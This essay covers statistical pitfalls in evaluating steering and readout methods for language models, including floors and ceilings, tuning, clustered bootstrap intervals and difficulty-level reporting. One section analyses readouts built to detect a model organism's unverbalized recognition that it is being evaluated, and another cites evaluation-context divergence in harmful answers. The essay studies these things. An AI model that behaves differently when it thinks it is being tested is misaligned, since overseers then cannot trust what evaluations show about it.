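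One likely reason is that detection requires only a direction that separates two sets of texts. If a probe relies partly on the style of GPT-4o mini, adding the probe's direction to the activations would push the model towards that style rather than the concept. ReFT-r1 is also trained to make the model more likely to produce answers that contain the concept.

The tuning may have widened the gap. To save compute, Wu and colleagues chose the training settings of the probe and ReFT-r1 by detection AUROC, and the only setting they tuned for steering was the steering strength. The supervised steering vector, which isn't on the leaderboard, had the lowest steering score of all, 0.026, even though it was trained only to steer. Unlike the other vectors, it had no fixed length, so the steering strengths that suited them may have been wrong for it.

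Some averages on the leaderboard cover only two of the four layers. HyperSteer leads prompting by 0.023 on the averages, but by 0.014 on the two layers where both have scores. ReFT-r1 averages 0.516 on the two layers that the filtered SAE entry covers, so those two methods are even closer there than on the leaderboard averages.

### A floor in the steering score

The judge gives each output three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: c for how well it expresses the concept, i for how closely it relates to the instruction, and f for fluency. The score is their harmonic mean,

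H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is 0 if any rating is 0.

Suppose the concept is basketball and the instruction is to explain how to boil an egg. One output is "hoop hoop dunk basketball basketball". The other describes the last seconds of a game in lively, grammatical prose but never mentions eggs.

| Output | c | i | f | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
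| Account of a game | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

A method that went from producing the first output to producing the second would now steer without breaking the model's grammar, but its score would still be 0. If the account also mentioned boiling water for an egg and earned an instruction rating of 1, the score would rise to 1.5.

The harmonic mean does prevent a worse problem, since an arithmetic mean would rank a method that did nothing above many that had some effect. An ordinary answer about eggs, with no steering, would be rated 0, 2 and 2, which gives an arithmetic mean of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0.

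Each output can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because the lowest score above zero is 1, a method's average also limits how many of its outputs can have scored above zero. If Wu and colleagues combined the ratings separately for each output, as their description suggests, at most 24% of DiffMean's outputs and 10% of the probe's scored above zero. Comparisons between weak methods therefore depend mostly on how often their outputs score above zero.

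Balasubramanian and Feizi's steering results show that a floor effect can hide partial success. On the combined score, HARP reached 0.20 and the SAE 0.02, and the SAE scored above zero on only one of the ten concepts. On the concept rating alone, HARP scored 0.78 and the SAE 0.42. The SAE did bring concepts into the text, but almost never in an answer that was also fluent and relevant. Reporting the concept, fluency and relevance ratings separately, with the share of zeros in each, would show this.

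### Tuning the strength

The steering strength is the number that multiplies the direction before it is added. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show its effect with an SAE feature related to hair and the prompt "She saw a". At low strength, the model describes a woman dressed in black, just as it would without steering. At medium strength, it describes a girl whose hair is a mess. At high strength, it repeats the word "hair".

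The range of steering strengths that work can be narrow. Wu and colleagues print three sample answers about natural selection in which ReFT-r1 steers towards enjoyable experiences. At a strength of 0.2, the answer doesn't contain the concept and scores 0. At 1.0, the ratings are 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. At 1.2, the answer fluently praises sunshine and laughter but never mentions natural selection. The ratings printed for that last sample contradict its text and match those for 0.2, so they look like a copying error. Testing only 0.2 and 1.2 would have missed the strength that worked.

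Raising the steering strength always lowered the instruction rating, regardless of method. The concept rating rose and then fell in the earlier layers, and mostly kept rising in the later ones. The combined score can be 0 either because too little strength left the concept rating at 0 or because too much reduced the instruction rating to 0.

Using the same steering strength for every method would compare them at different points in their usable ranges. Their scales also differ. Balasubramanian and Feizi tried strengths from 0.4 to 60 for the SAE and from 10 to 800 for HARP. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each method and concept, chose the best strength using five instructions, and scored it on five others.

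The separate instructions matter most when scores are near the floor. Suppose that at every strength, a method has a 10% chance of scoring 1 on any output and otherwise scores 0, so its true average is 0.10. If the results at the 14 strengths are independent, the highest of the 14 averages over five instructions will be about 0.36. Reporting that number would more than triple the method's score, whereas testing the chosen strength on five new instructions gives 0.10 on average.

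Five instructions can also be too few to find the right strength. If a method succeeds 10% of the time at one strength and never at the others, it has a 59% chance of scoring zero at every strength, which makes the choice a guess. The floor lowers a weak method's score twice, once in tuning and again in the final test. A researcher could avoid this by using more instructions to choose the strength, or by picking the strength with the highest average concept rating among those that keep the other two ratings above a set minimum.

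### When a low score reflects the choice of feature

Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs had steered badly in AxBench because most of the chosen features detect a concept in the input without promoting it in the output. To measure how strongly a feature promotes its concept, they amplified the feature while the model read a neutral phrase. The feature's output score measured how much this raised the probability of the words that the logit lens associates with it. They discarded features with an output score below 0.1 and repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B.

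| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe the difference between the first row and the third as a two- to threefold improvement. The filter accounts for about 70% of this gain at layer 20 but only a quarter at layer 31. The rest appeared before they applied the filter and comes from differences between the two experiments.

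Arad and colleagues suggest that their sample of instructions or an unstable judge could explain those differences. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged each rating over five outputs before taking the harmonic mean. Averaging first can raise a score but not lower it, compared with scoring each output separately and then averaging. For example, two outputs rated 2, 0, 2 and 0, 2, 2 would each score 0 separately, but their average ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.2.

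The filter also changes which concepts are tested, because each AxBench concept belongs to one SAE feature and is removed with it. The filtered average therefore covers fewer concepts than the average for ReFT-r1, and the remaining concepts may be easier for any method to steer. Scoring ReFT-r1 and DiffMean on the remaining concepts, with the same judge, would show how much of the gap the filter really closes.

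Even so, the rise from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 is good evidence that poor feature selection lowered the original SAE score. The judge's input doesn't include the output score, so the result isn't circular. Arad and colleagues' other main test is weaker evidence, because it counts how often the generated text contains the same logit-lens words that define the output score.

Three studies have scored steering with SAE features at layer 31 of this model, with averages of 0.02, 0.14 and 0.39. They used different concepts, judges and steering strengths, so scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other.

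### Steering that works when lenses read nothing

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared lenses with steering on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's plural, in six models. The steering used function vectors, each of which is the average activation on prompts that include worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding a function vector to the model's activations should make the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt.

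On Llama-3.1-8B, a function vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. This is probably the result for the best of eight prompt wordings, since the average over all eight was 66.5%. On the same task, the logit lens had the capital among its top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer, and the tuned lens did no better. Nadaf concludes that steering can work through information that the lenses can't decode.

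However, the lenses and the function vector weren't handling the same information. Nadaf ran the lenses on prompts without steering, so the model had no indication that it should answer the way the examples did. The function vector supplies a task, such as "give the capital", and the model's later layers compute the answer, so a comparable readout would have to detect the task.

The logit lens did best at the last layer, where it reproduces the model's own output. Its low score there means that the unsteered model rarely ranked the capital among its ten most likely next tokens, so no accurate lens at that layer could have scored much higher.

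The scoring rules also differ. Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while a lens reading counts only if it gives a particular first token. When Nadaf applied the logit lens to the steered model, it still identified the capital for at most 7.8% of prompts. If that test included the last layer, as the unsteered one did, the steered model must usually have produced some other token first, or a different form of the expected one. Scoring both methods on the first token would show how much of the gap is due to the different scoring rules.

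A floor score shows only that the lens ranks the chosen token low at the positions tested. In Nadaf's follow-up, a small nonlinear probe recovered more from unsteered activations. It had the right capital in its top ten for 39.6% of test prompts, 27 points more than the same probe trained on shuffled labels. The exact figure is uncertain because he tested the probe on only about 18 countries, all absent from its training data. His tuned lens was also restricted to rescaling and shifting each coordinate.

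Nadaf sorted all 72 combinations of task and model by whether each score exceeded 0.10.

| | Steering above 0.10 | Steering at or below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens above 0.10 | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens at or below 0.10 | 10 | 1 |

The threshold turns a small difference near the floor into the difference between failure and success. A lens score of 0.056 corresponds to 5 countries in 90, and 10 would have counted as success. In one case, the tuned lens went from failure to success when its score rose from 0.047 to 0.128. The threshold also puts steering accuracies of 0.11 and 0.96 in the same category.

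A single threshold also does not account for how well guessing works on each task. When the task was to name an object's colour, the nonlinear probe had the right colour in its top ten for 82% to 88% of prompts, but probes trained on shuffled labels did at least as well because there are few colours. Nadaf therefore judged this probe by its selectivity, but the lens and steering scores also need a floor for each task.

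### Variation across models and tasks

Steering results from one model do not reliably predict results on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that many models showed no improvement or became worse.

One of the three, DoLa, uses the logit lens to favour words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B model from 26% to 32%. Of the other nine models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, even though Da Silva and colleagues reported the best setting for each. Accuracy without steering ranged from 23% to 44%, so a ceiling effect can't explain why most of the models didn't improve.

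They also found an error in how the original DoLa study computed its scores. Correcting it lowered the same Llama model's score on another measure from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without steering.

The difficulty of a steering task also depends on the model. In Nadaf's experiments, function vectors for naming a thing's category reached an accuracy of 0.085 on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.902 on the base version of Gemma-2-9B. For plurals, the accuracy on Gemma was at least 0.998. Two steering methods would probably tie at the floor on the category task with Llama and at the ceiling on plurals with Gemma, even if the methods were very different.

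Steering worked best on tasks that a model could already do fairly well without examples or steering, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models. A model's unsteered accuracy is therefore a quick first guide to which tasks are worth including in a pilot on that model.

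## Reporting results by difficulty level

A method's average accuracy over a whole test set depends partly on the set's mix of easy, medium and hard items. Two researchers can measure the same accuracy for each method at every level and still report different gaps between the methods, or even a different best method, because their test sets contain different proportions of each level.

### What one average hides

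The table shows invented accuracies for four methods at three difficulty levels. One average weights the levels equally, and the other puts 80% of the weight on the easy items and 10% on each of the other two levels.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Equal thirds | 80/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.633 | 0.876 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.567 | 0.856 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.630 | 0.882 |
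| D | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.650 | 0.860 |

Method A leads B by 6.7 points with equal thirds and by 2.0 points with the second mix. B makes almost twice as many mistakes as A on medium items, which account for 90% of the gap under either weighting. Someone who saw only the overall scores from the second mix, 0.876 and 0.856, might call the methods nearly equal.

Whether C or D scores higher overall depends on the mix of difficulty levels. D leads 0.65 to 0.63 with equal thirds, but C leads 0.882 to 0.860 with the second mix. If medium and hard items are equally common, C overtakes D when easy items make up more than about 56% of the set. A researcher may choose a mix without noticing. If a test set has 800 easy items and 100 at each of the other levels, dividing the number of right answers by 1,000 applies the second mix.

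The type of average can also change which method scores better. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, note that there is no clear way to account for difficulty when averaging over tasks, and that a simple average implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more headroom. They list the geometric mean and the average rank among the alternatives. The simple average favours D. With equal weight on each level, C and D have the same geometric mean, 0.563, and C has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67.

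A geometric mean also gives too much weight to small differences near the floor, because it depends on ratios. In the comparison of A and B, the 2-point difference on hard items counts about 70% as much as the 18-point difference on medium items, even though the 2-point difference could easily be noise.

Dehghani and colleagues showed that the choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with eight tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

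They found a similar pattern in Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs. The model with the best overall score came first on none of the five tasks they list separately. When they left out each of those tasks in turn, three different models had the best overall score.

These counts don't separate real differences from noise. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design, so top models with similar scores may have changed order by chance. *The Benchmark Lottery* is good evidence that rankings depend on the choice of tasks, but because the tasks differ in kind as well as difficulty, it doesn't show how much of that dependence comes from difficulty. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) explicitly aims to preserve the ranking when choosing a smaller set of datasets, which also keeps any bias from the larger set's mix of easy and hard tasks.

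### Four benchmarks and one median

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained a language model to write a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a prompt as an evaluation. It then used readouts built on the original model to predict the sign from activations that came before it. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each type of readout, using activations from just before the model began to reason.

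| Benchmark | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The lens's median score of 0.717 is halfway between its scores on BBH and EvalAwareBench, and it doesn't represent the lens's performance on any of the four benchmarks well. The lens scores much higher on WildChat and near chance on Triggers. The median also makes the lens look best overall, although it leads only on WildChat. Using the mean instead shrinks its lead over the probe from 0.056 to 0.022.

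The scores don't justify labeling WildChat easy and Triggers hard. If the benchmarks differed mainly in difficulty, their scores should fall in roughly the same order for all three readouts, but the order is different for each. For example, the oracle scores 0.14 higher on EvalAwareBench than on WildChat, while the probe scores 0.28 lower.

Prompts in BBH, a set of reasoning questions, begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. All three scores in the table are far below this first-word baseline, so they are poor evidence that the readouts detected the model's recognition of a test.

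The label may also mean different things on different benchmarks. Across all the prompts in the study, the sign tended to appear more often where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test item (a correlation of 0.42), but no more often where it had remarked that the user's purpose was to evaluate it (−0.09). The original model made the first kind of remark in 44.5% of its responses on BBH. On Triggers, which consists of harmful requests edited to hint at an evaluation, it made the first kind in only 8% of responses and the second kind in 27%. A readout that responds to suspicion about the user's purpose would therefore look worse on Triggers for a reason unrelated to how faint the concept is.

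The amount of evidence also differs. The model wrote the sign for 63.2% of BBH prompts and 4.8% of Triggers prompts. The lens's 95% interval on Triggers runs from 0.454 to 0.578, about three times as wide as on BBH. These differences are a good reason to report all four scores. The researchers would have needed to fix a grading rule in advance and use items that were alike in other respects to present the scores as difficulty levels.

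### A results table

Suppose each item asks which of ten concepts a text expresses, so guessing is right 10% of the time. The same 60 concepts appear at every level, with ten items per concept. A table for methods A and B could look like this.

| Level | Items (concepts) | Floor | Ceiling | A | B | A − B in points, 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 (60) | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.7) | Uninformative: ceiling |
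| Medium | 600 (60) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 18.0 (12.6 to 23.4) | A is better |
| Hard | 600 (60) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 2.0 (−1.8 to 5.8) | Uninformative: floor |

The floor and ceiling have the same meaning as in Garg's framework. The two columns show that 0.98 is a perfect score here and that B's 0.62 is well above the score obtainable from the wording of the texts alone.

The columns for items and differences follow *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the number of groups of related questions. For a comparison of two models, he recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the models' scores.

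The easy level is better described as "uninformative" than "tied", and readers can use the last column to avoid this common misreading. The easy level has the narrowest interval in the table, and the two methods would pass an equivalence test there with a margin of 3 points, but this is weak evidence of equality when scores are near the ceiling. On the hard level, A's score of 0.12 has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it can't be distinguished from the floor.

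A level should get this mark only if every method is at the same limit. If A had scored 0.30 on the hard items and B 0.10, the scores would show that A reads something B doesn't. The gap could still understate A's advantage, because B could not have scored lower.

### Resampling whole concepts

The intervals in the table assume that items about the same concept tend to succeed or fail together. If a probe for basketball has learned a poor direction, it will miss many of the basketball items, so ten basketball items provide less information than ten items about different concepts. A paired bootstrap clustered by concept accounts for this.

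1. Score both methods on every item and record each item's concept and level.
2. Draw 60 concepts at random with replacement from the original 60. For each one drawn, take all its items at every level, with the results of both methods. A concept drawn twice counts twice.
3. Compute the scores of A and B at each level and subtract. Compute the weighted average and any comparison between levels from the same draw.
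4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each difference are the ends of its 95% interval.

The bootstrap is paired because A and B keep the same items in every draw, and clustered because a concept's items stay together. In other fields, the cluster is whatever the items share. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) resamples 24 source tables to get intervals for the 154 test cases built from them. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about aerial video, resamples 100 pairs of videos, each with its twelve questions. It recomputes differences between scores within each draw instead of subtracting the ends of separate intervals. A claim such as "A's lead is larger on medium items than on hard ones" also requires computing the difference within each draw, because the two leads come from the same concepts.

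Correcting for clustering can increase the estimated uncertainty a little or a lot. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares language models on research ideas, resampling groups of six related comparisons instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The most common ranking was the same in all 10,000 draws. Miller reports that standard errors grew by 10% on one reading-comprehension test and threefold on another. The correction can also change conclusions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examined nine pairs of neighbouring models near the top of a leaderboard. When it treated questions on the same subject as related, the number of pairs that the test was too small to separate reliably rose from four to six.

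For a plain average over many items, Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary, because a formula gives the same standard error:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) ]² ).

Here d_ic is A's score minus B's on item i of concept c, and d̄ is the average difference. The inner sum adds the deviations within a concept before the total is squared, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. The bootstrap is simpler for metrics that aren't averages of item scores, such as AUROC.

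Neither method accounts for variation between training runs, which was often large in Chanin's audit, so a comparison of autoencoder designs also needs several trained copies of each design.

### How many items a level needs

Suppose the 95% interval for A − B should reach 5 points on either side. Half the width of the interval is 1.96 · √(σ²D/n), where σ² is the variance of the difference on a single item and D is the increase in variance due to clustering. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives

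n ≈ 1,537 · σ² · D.

For right-or-wrong answers, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* gives the variance as

σ² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ · √( p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B(1 − p_B) ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' answers. With m items per concept, D = 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between the differences on two items of the same concept.

On the medium level, p_A is 0.80 and p_B is 0.62. If ρ is 0.4, then σ² is 0.24, and the level needs about 370 unrelated items. If r is 0.1 and each concept has ten items, D is 1.9 and the requirement rises to about 700 items, or 70 concepts. The 600 items in the table fall slightly short, with an interval of ±5.4 points.

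The value of 0.1 for r is an assumption, though the widening of 11% to 27% in *What Proves You Wrong* corresponds to values of about 0.05 to 0.12. A pilot can estimate r for the methods being compared. Each additional item about the same concept helps less than the one before. If r is 0.1, the medium level needs at least 37 concepts, however many items each one has.

For a first plan, it is safer to assume that each method is right half the time and that their answers are unrelated. Then σ² is 0.5, and the number of items needed rises to about 1,460 at ten per concept. For the easy level, the formula gives only about 70 items, but each method would then make one or two mistakes on average, far too few for the formula to be accurate.

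To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points, a study needs about twice as many items as it needs for an interval of this width.

### When the gap grows with difficulty

Authors often want to say that a method's advantage is greatest on hard items. This claim describes an interaction, meaning that the difference between methods changes with difficulty level, and whether it holds may depend entirely on the scale of measurement. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem with an imaginary memory experiment in which scores fall between 5 and 20 seconds in two conditions, but fall further in the second. A researcher might conclude that people forget faster in the second condition, but that conclusion may also depend on the scale.

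Loftus drew four curves that could relate the quality of a memory to the chance of a right answer. On all four, a better memory gives a higher chance of a right answer. Two of the curves imply that people forget faster in the second condition, the third that they forget equally fast in both, and the fourth that they forget more slowly in the second. The scores are identical in all four cases, so they can't support any conclusion about the speed of forgetting until someone specifies the curve.

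Here is the same problem with two readout methods.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of B | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of A | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gap in points | 15 | 25 |
| Odds of a right answer, B | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds of a right answer, A | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A's advantage grows from 15 to 25 percentage points, but its odds are three times the other method's at both levels, so the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) stays at 1.10. The gap in points can also stay the same while the gap in log-odds changes. Scores of 0.95 and 0.85 are 10 points apart, as are 0.55 and 0.45, but the first gap is 1.21 in log-odds and the second is 0.40.

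In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) describe floor and ceiling effects as one case of this wider problem. In their example of a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though no floor or ceiling is involved. When they surveyed psychologists and reviewed a year of articles in one journal, they found that most researchers were still unaware of Loftus's point after 33 years.

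The right scale depends on the purpose. A company choosing a monitor cares about the number of mistakes, so percentage points are the right scale for its decision. Replacing B with A would prevent 25 mistakes per 100 hard items and 15 per 100 easy ones. A claim that A is especially suited to difficult concepts is about the underlying strength that the score is meant to measure, so it needs an argument for using a particular scale.

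Log-odds aren't always the right choice. If the items in the table were balanced yes-or-no questions, B's accuracy of 0.50 on the hard level would be no better than chance. Correcting for guessing would reduce that accuracy to zero, which would make A's advantage in log-odds infinite.

Loftus showed that one kind of interaction, in which the methods change order, remains under any increasing rescaling of the scores. C beats D on easy items and loses to D on medium ones, so no such rescaling applied to both methods can remove the interaction. This conclusion requires both leads to be real. With the numbers of items and correlations assumed above, C's 4-point lead on easy items and D's 15-point lead on medium items would both be significantly different from zero, but C's 5-point lead on hard items would not.

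A and B tie on easy items and differ on medium ones, which makes their interaction borderline between removable and non-removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues add a separate category for such cases. An exact tie in strength would remain a tie under any rescaling, but scores can tie at a ceiling even when the strengths differ.

### When a mixed-effects logistic model helps

A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the advantage in log-odds directly from right-or-wrong answers. For an item at level ℓ,

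log-odds(right) = μ_ℓ + (β + δ_ℓ)x + u_concept + v_item,

where x is 1 for method A and 0 for method B. The term μ_ℓ sets how often B succeeds at that level. A's advantage is β at a chosen reference level, and δ_ℓ is the amount by which the advantage differs at level ℓ. In the table above, δ would be zero. The last two terms let some concepts and items be harder than others. The advantage should usually be allowed to vary between concepts too, because otherwise the interval for β is likely to be too narrow.

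Such a model is useful when concepts have unequal numbers of items, when some results are missing, or when several methods share the same items. It can combine evidence from all difficulty levels into one estimate of the advantage and test whether that advantage changes between levels.

A logistic model doesn't fix the problem at difficulty levels where scores are at a floor or ceiling. If method A gets every easy item right, its best-fitting advantage at that level is infinite, and the reported estimate depends on how the software handles that case. The standard logistic model also doesn't account for guessing, and it doesn't apply to AUROC.

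Even a simpler logistic model becomes unstable when there are few clusters and the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether the effect of making a prompt look like an evaluation differed between two models, using 20 items with 84 outputs each. For harmful answers, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025, and a bootstrap that resampled whole items gave 0.18. The estimate had the same sign in 99.5% of the bootstrap draws, but some draws contained so few harmful answers that the standard errors became unreliable. The study kept 0.025 as its main result. A more cautious reading is that the direction of the difference is fairly clear but the strength of the evidence is uncertain. Including more items would help more than choosing between the two tests.

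### The case for a single number

A single number is useful for several reasons. Someone choosing a monitor has to pick one method, and a table with three separate results may not show which one to choose. An average fixed in advance stops authors from emphasising whichever level suits them, and because it uses every item, its interval is narrower than most single-level intervals. Testing levels separately also increases the risk of a false positive. With five independent levels and no true difference at any of them, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level is 23%.

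These arguments support publishing an average, but researchers can publish the results for each level alongside it. They can also state the weights and explain where they come from. If 80% of the texts a monitor will process resemble the easy level, the 80/10/10 mix is the right one for that monitor, and C is the better choice. If nobody knows what texts the monitor will process, equal weights are a convention, and researchers should say so. For C and D, they could add that the winner changes when easy items make up 56% of the set, so that readers can apply their own mix.

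A plot of each method's score by level, with the floor and ceiling drawn in, should appear beside the average so that readers can see whether a lead comes from one level or several. Levels at a floor or ceiling should stay in the plot, marked as uninformative. Dropping them would overstate how much the choice of method matters to someone whose texts are mostly easy. Treating them as ties would suggest that the methods are equally strong at those levels.

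### Small levels and late choices

Dividing the same items into more levels makes each level's score noisier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, on which a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. If a researcher divided that set into five levels of about 33 problems each, the standard error at each level would be almost 9 points.

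Noise of that size can make A seem to excel at some levels even when its true lead is the same at all of them. Suppose there are ten levels, each with the same true lead, 50 unrelated items and the variance of the medium level above. Each observed lead has a standard error of about 7 points, so on average the largest of the ten will be about 11 points too high and the smallest about 11 points too low.

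Three or four levels with several hundred items each are usually more informative than many small ones. Researchers should also set a rule before scoring for merging neighbouring levels that turn out too small. If they plan to highlight any level that shows a difference, they need wider confidence intervals. With five levels, using 99% intervals instead of 95% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but makes each interval 31% wider. Restoring the original width takes about 73% more items.

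Choosing the levels after seeing the results is a bigger danger. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalysed a published comparison of prediction methods under every combination of a set of reasonable choices, such as which datasets and performance measure to use. Almost any method could reach almost any rank. The ranks varied less, but still considerably, when the choices were made one at a time, as a researcher looking for a good result might make them. They varied more when there were fewer datasets, so the danger may be greater in comparisons with only three or four levels.

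The study of evaluation awareness shows how much choosing a query after seeing the results can inflate a method's lead. The activation oracle's median of 0.632 comes from the best of 18 ways of querying it, chosen on the same four benchmarks. With the same query, the original model without the oracle's training reached 0.362, which suggests that the training added 0.27. When the researchers also chose the best of the 18 queries for the untrained model, its median rose to 0.580 and the difference shrank to about 0.05. They concluded that the oracle added at most a little. Choosing the boundaries between difficulty levels after seeing the results can have the same effect, because moving a few borderline items can turn a near-tie on "hard" items into a lead.

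It is therefore best to publish the levels and weights before scoring any method. If researchers find a revealing way to divide the items only after scoring, they can still report it as exploratory, show how the result changes when the boundaries move, and test it on new items.
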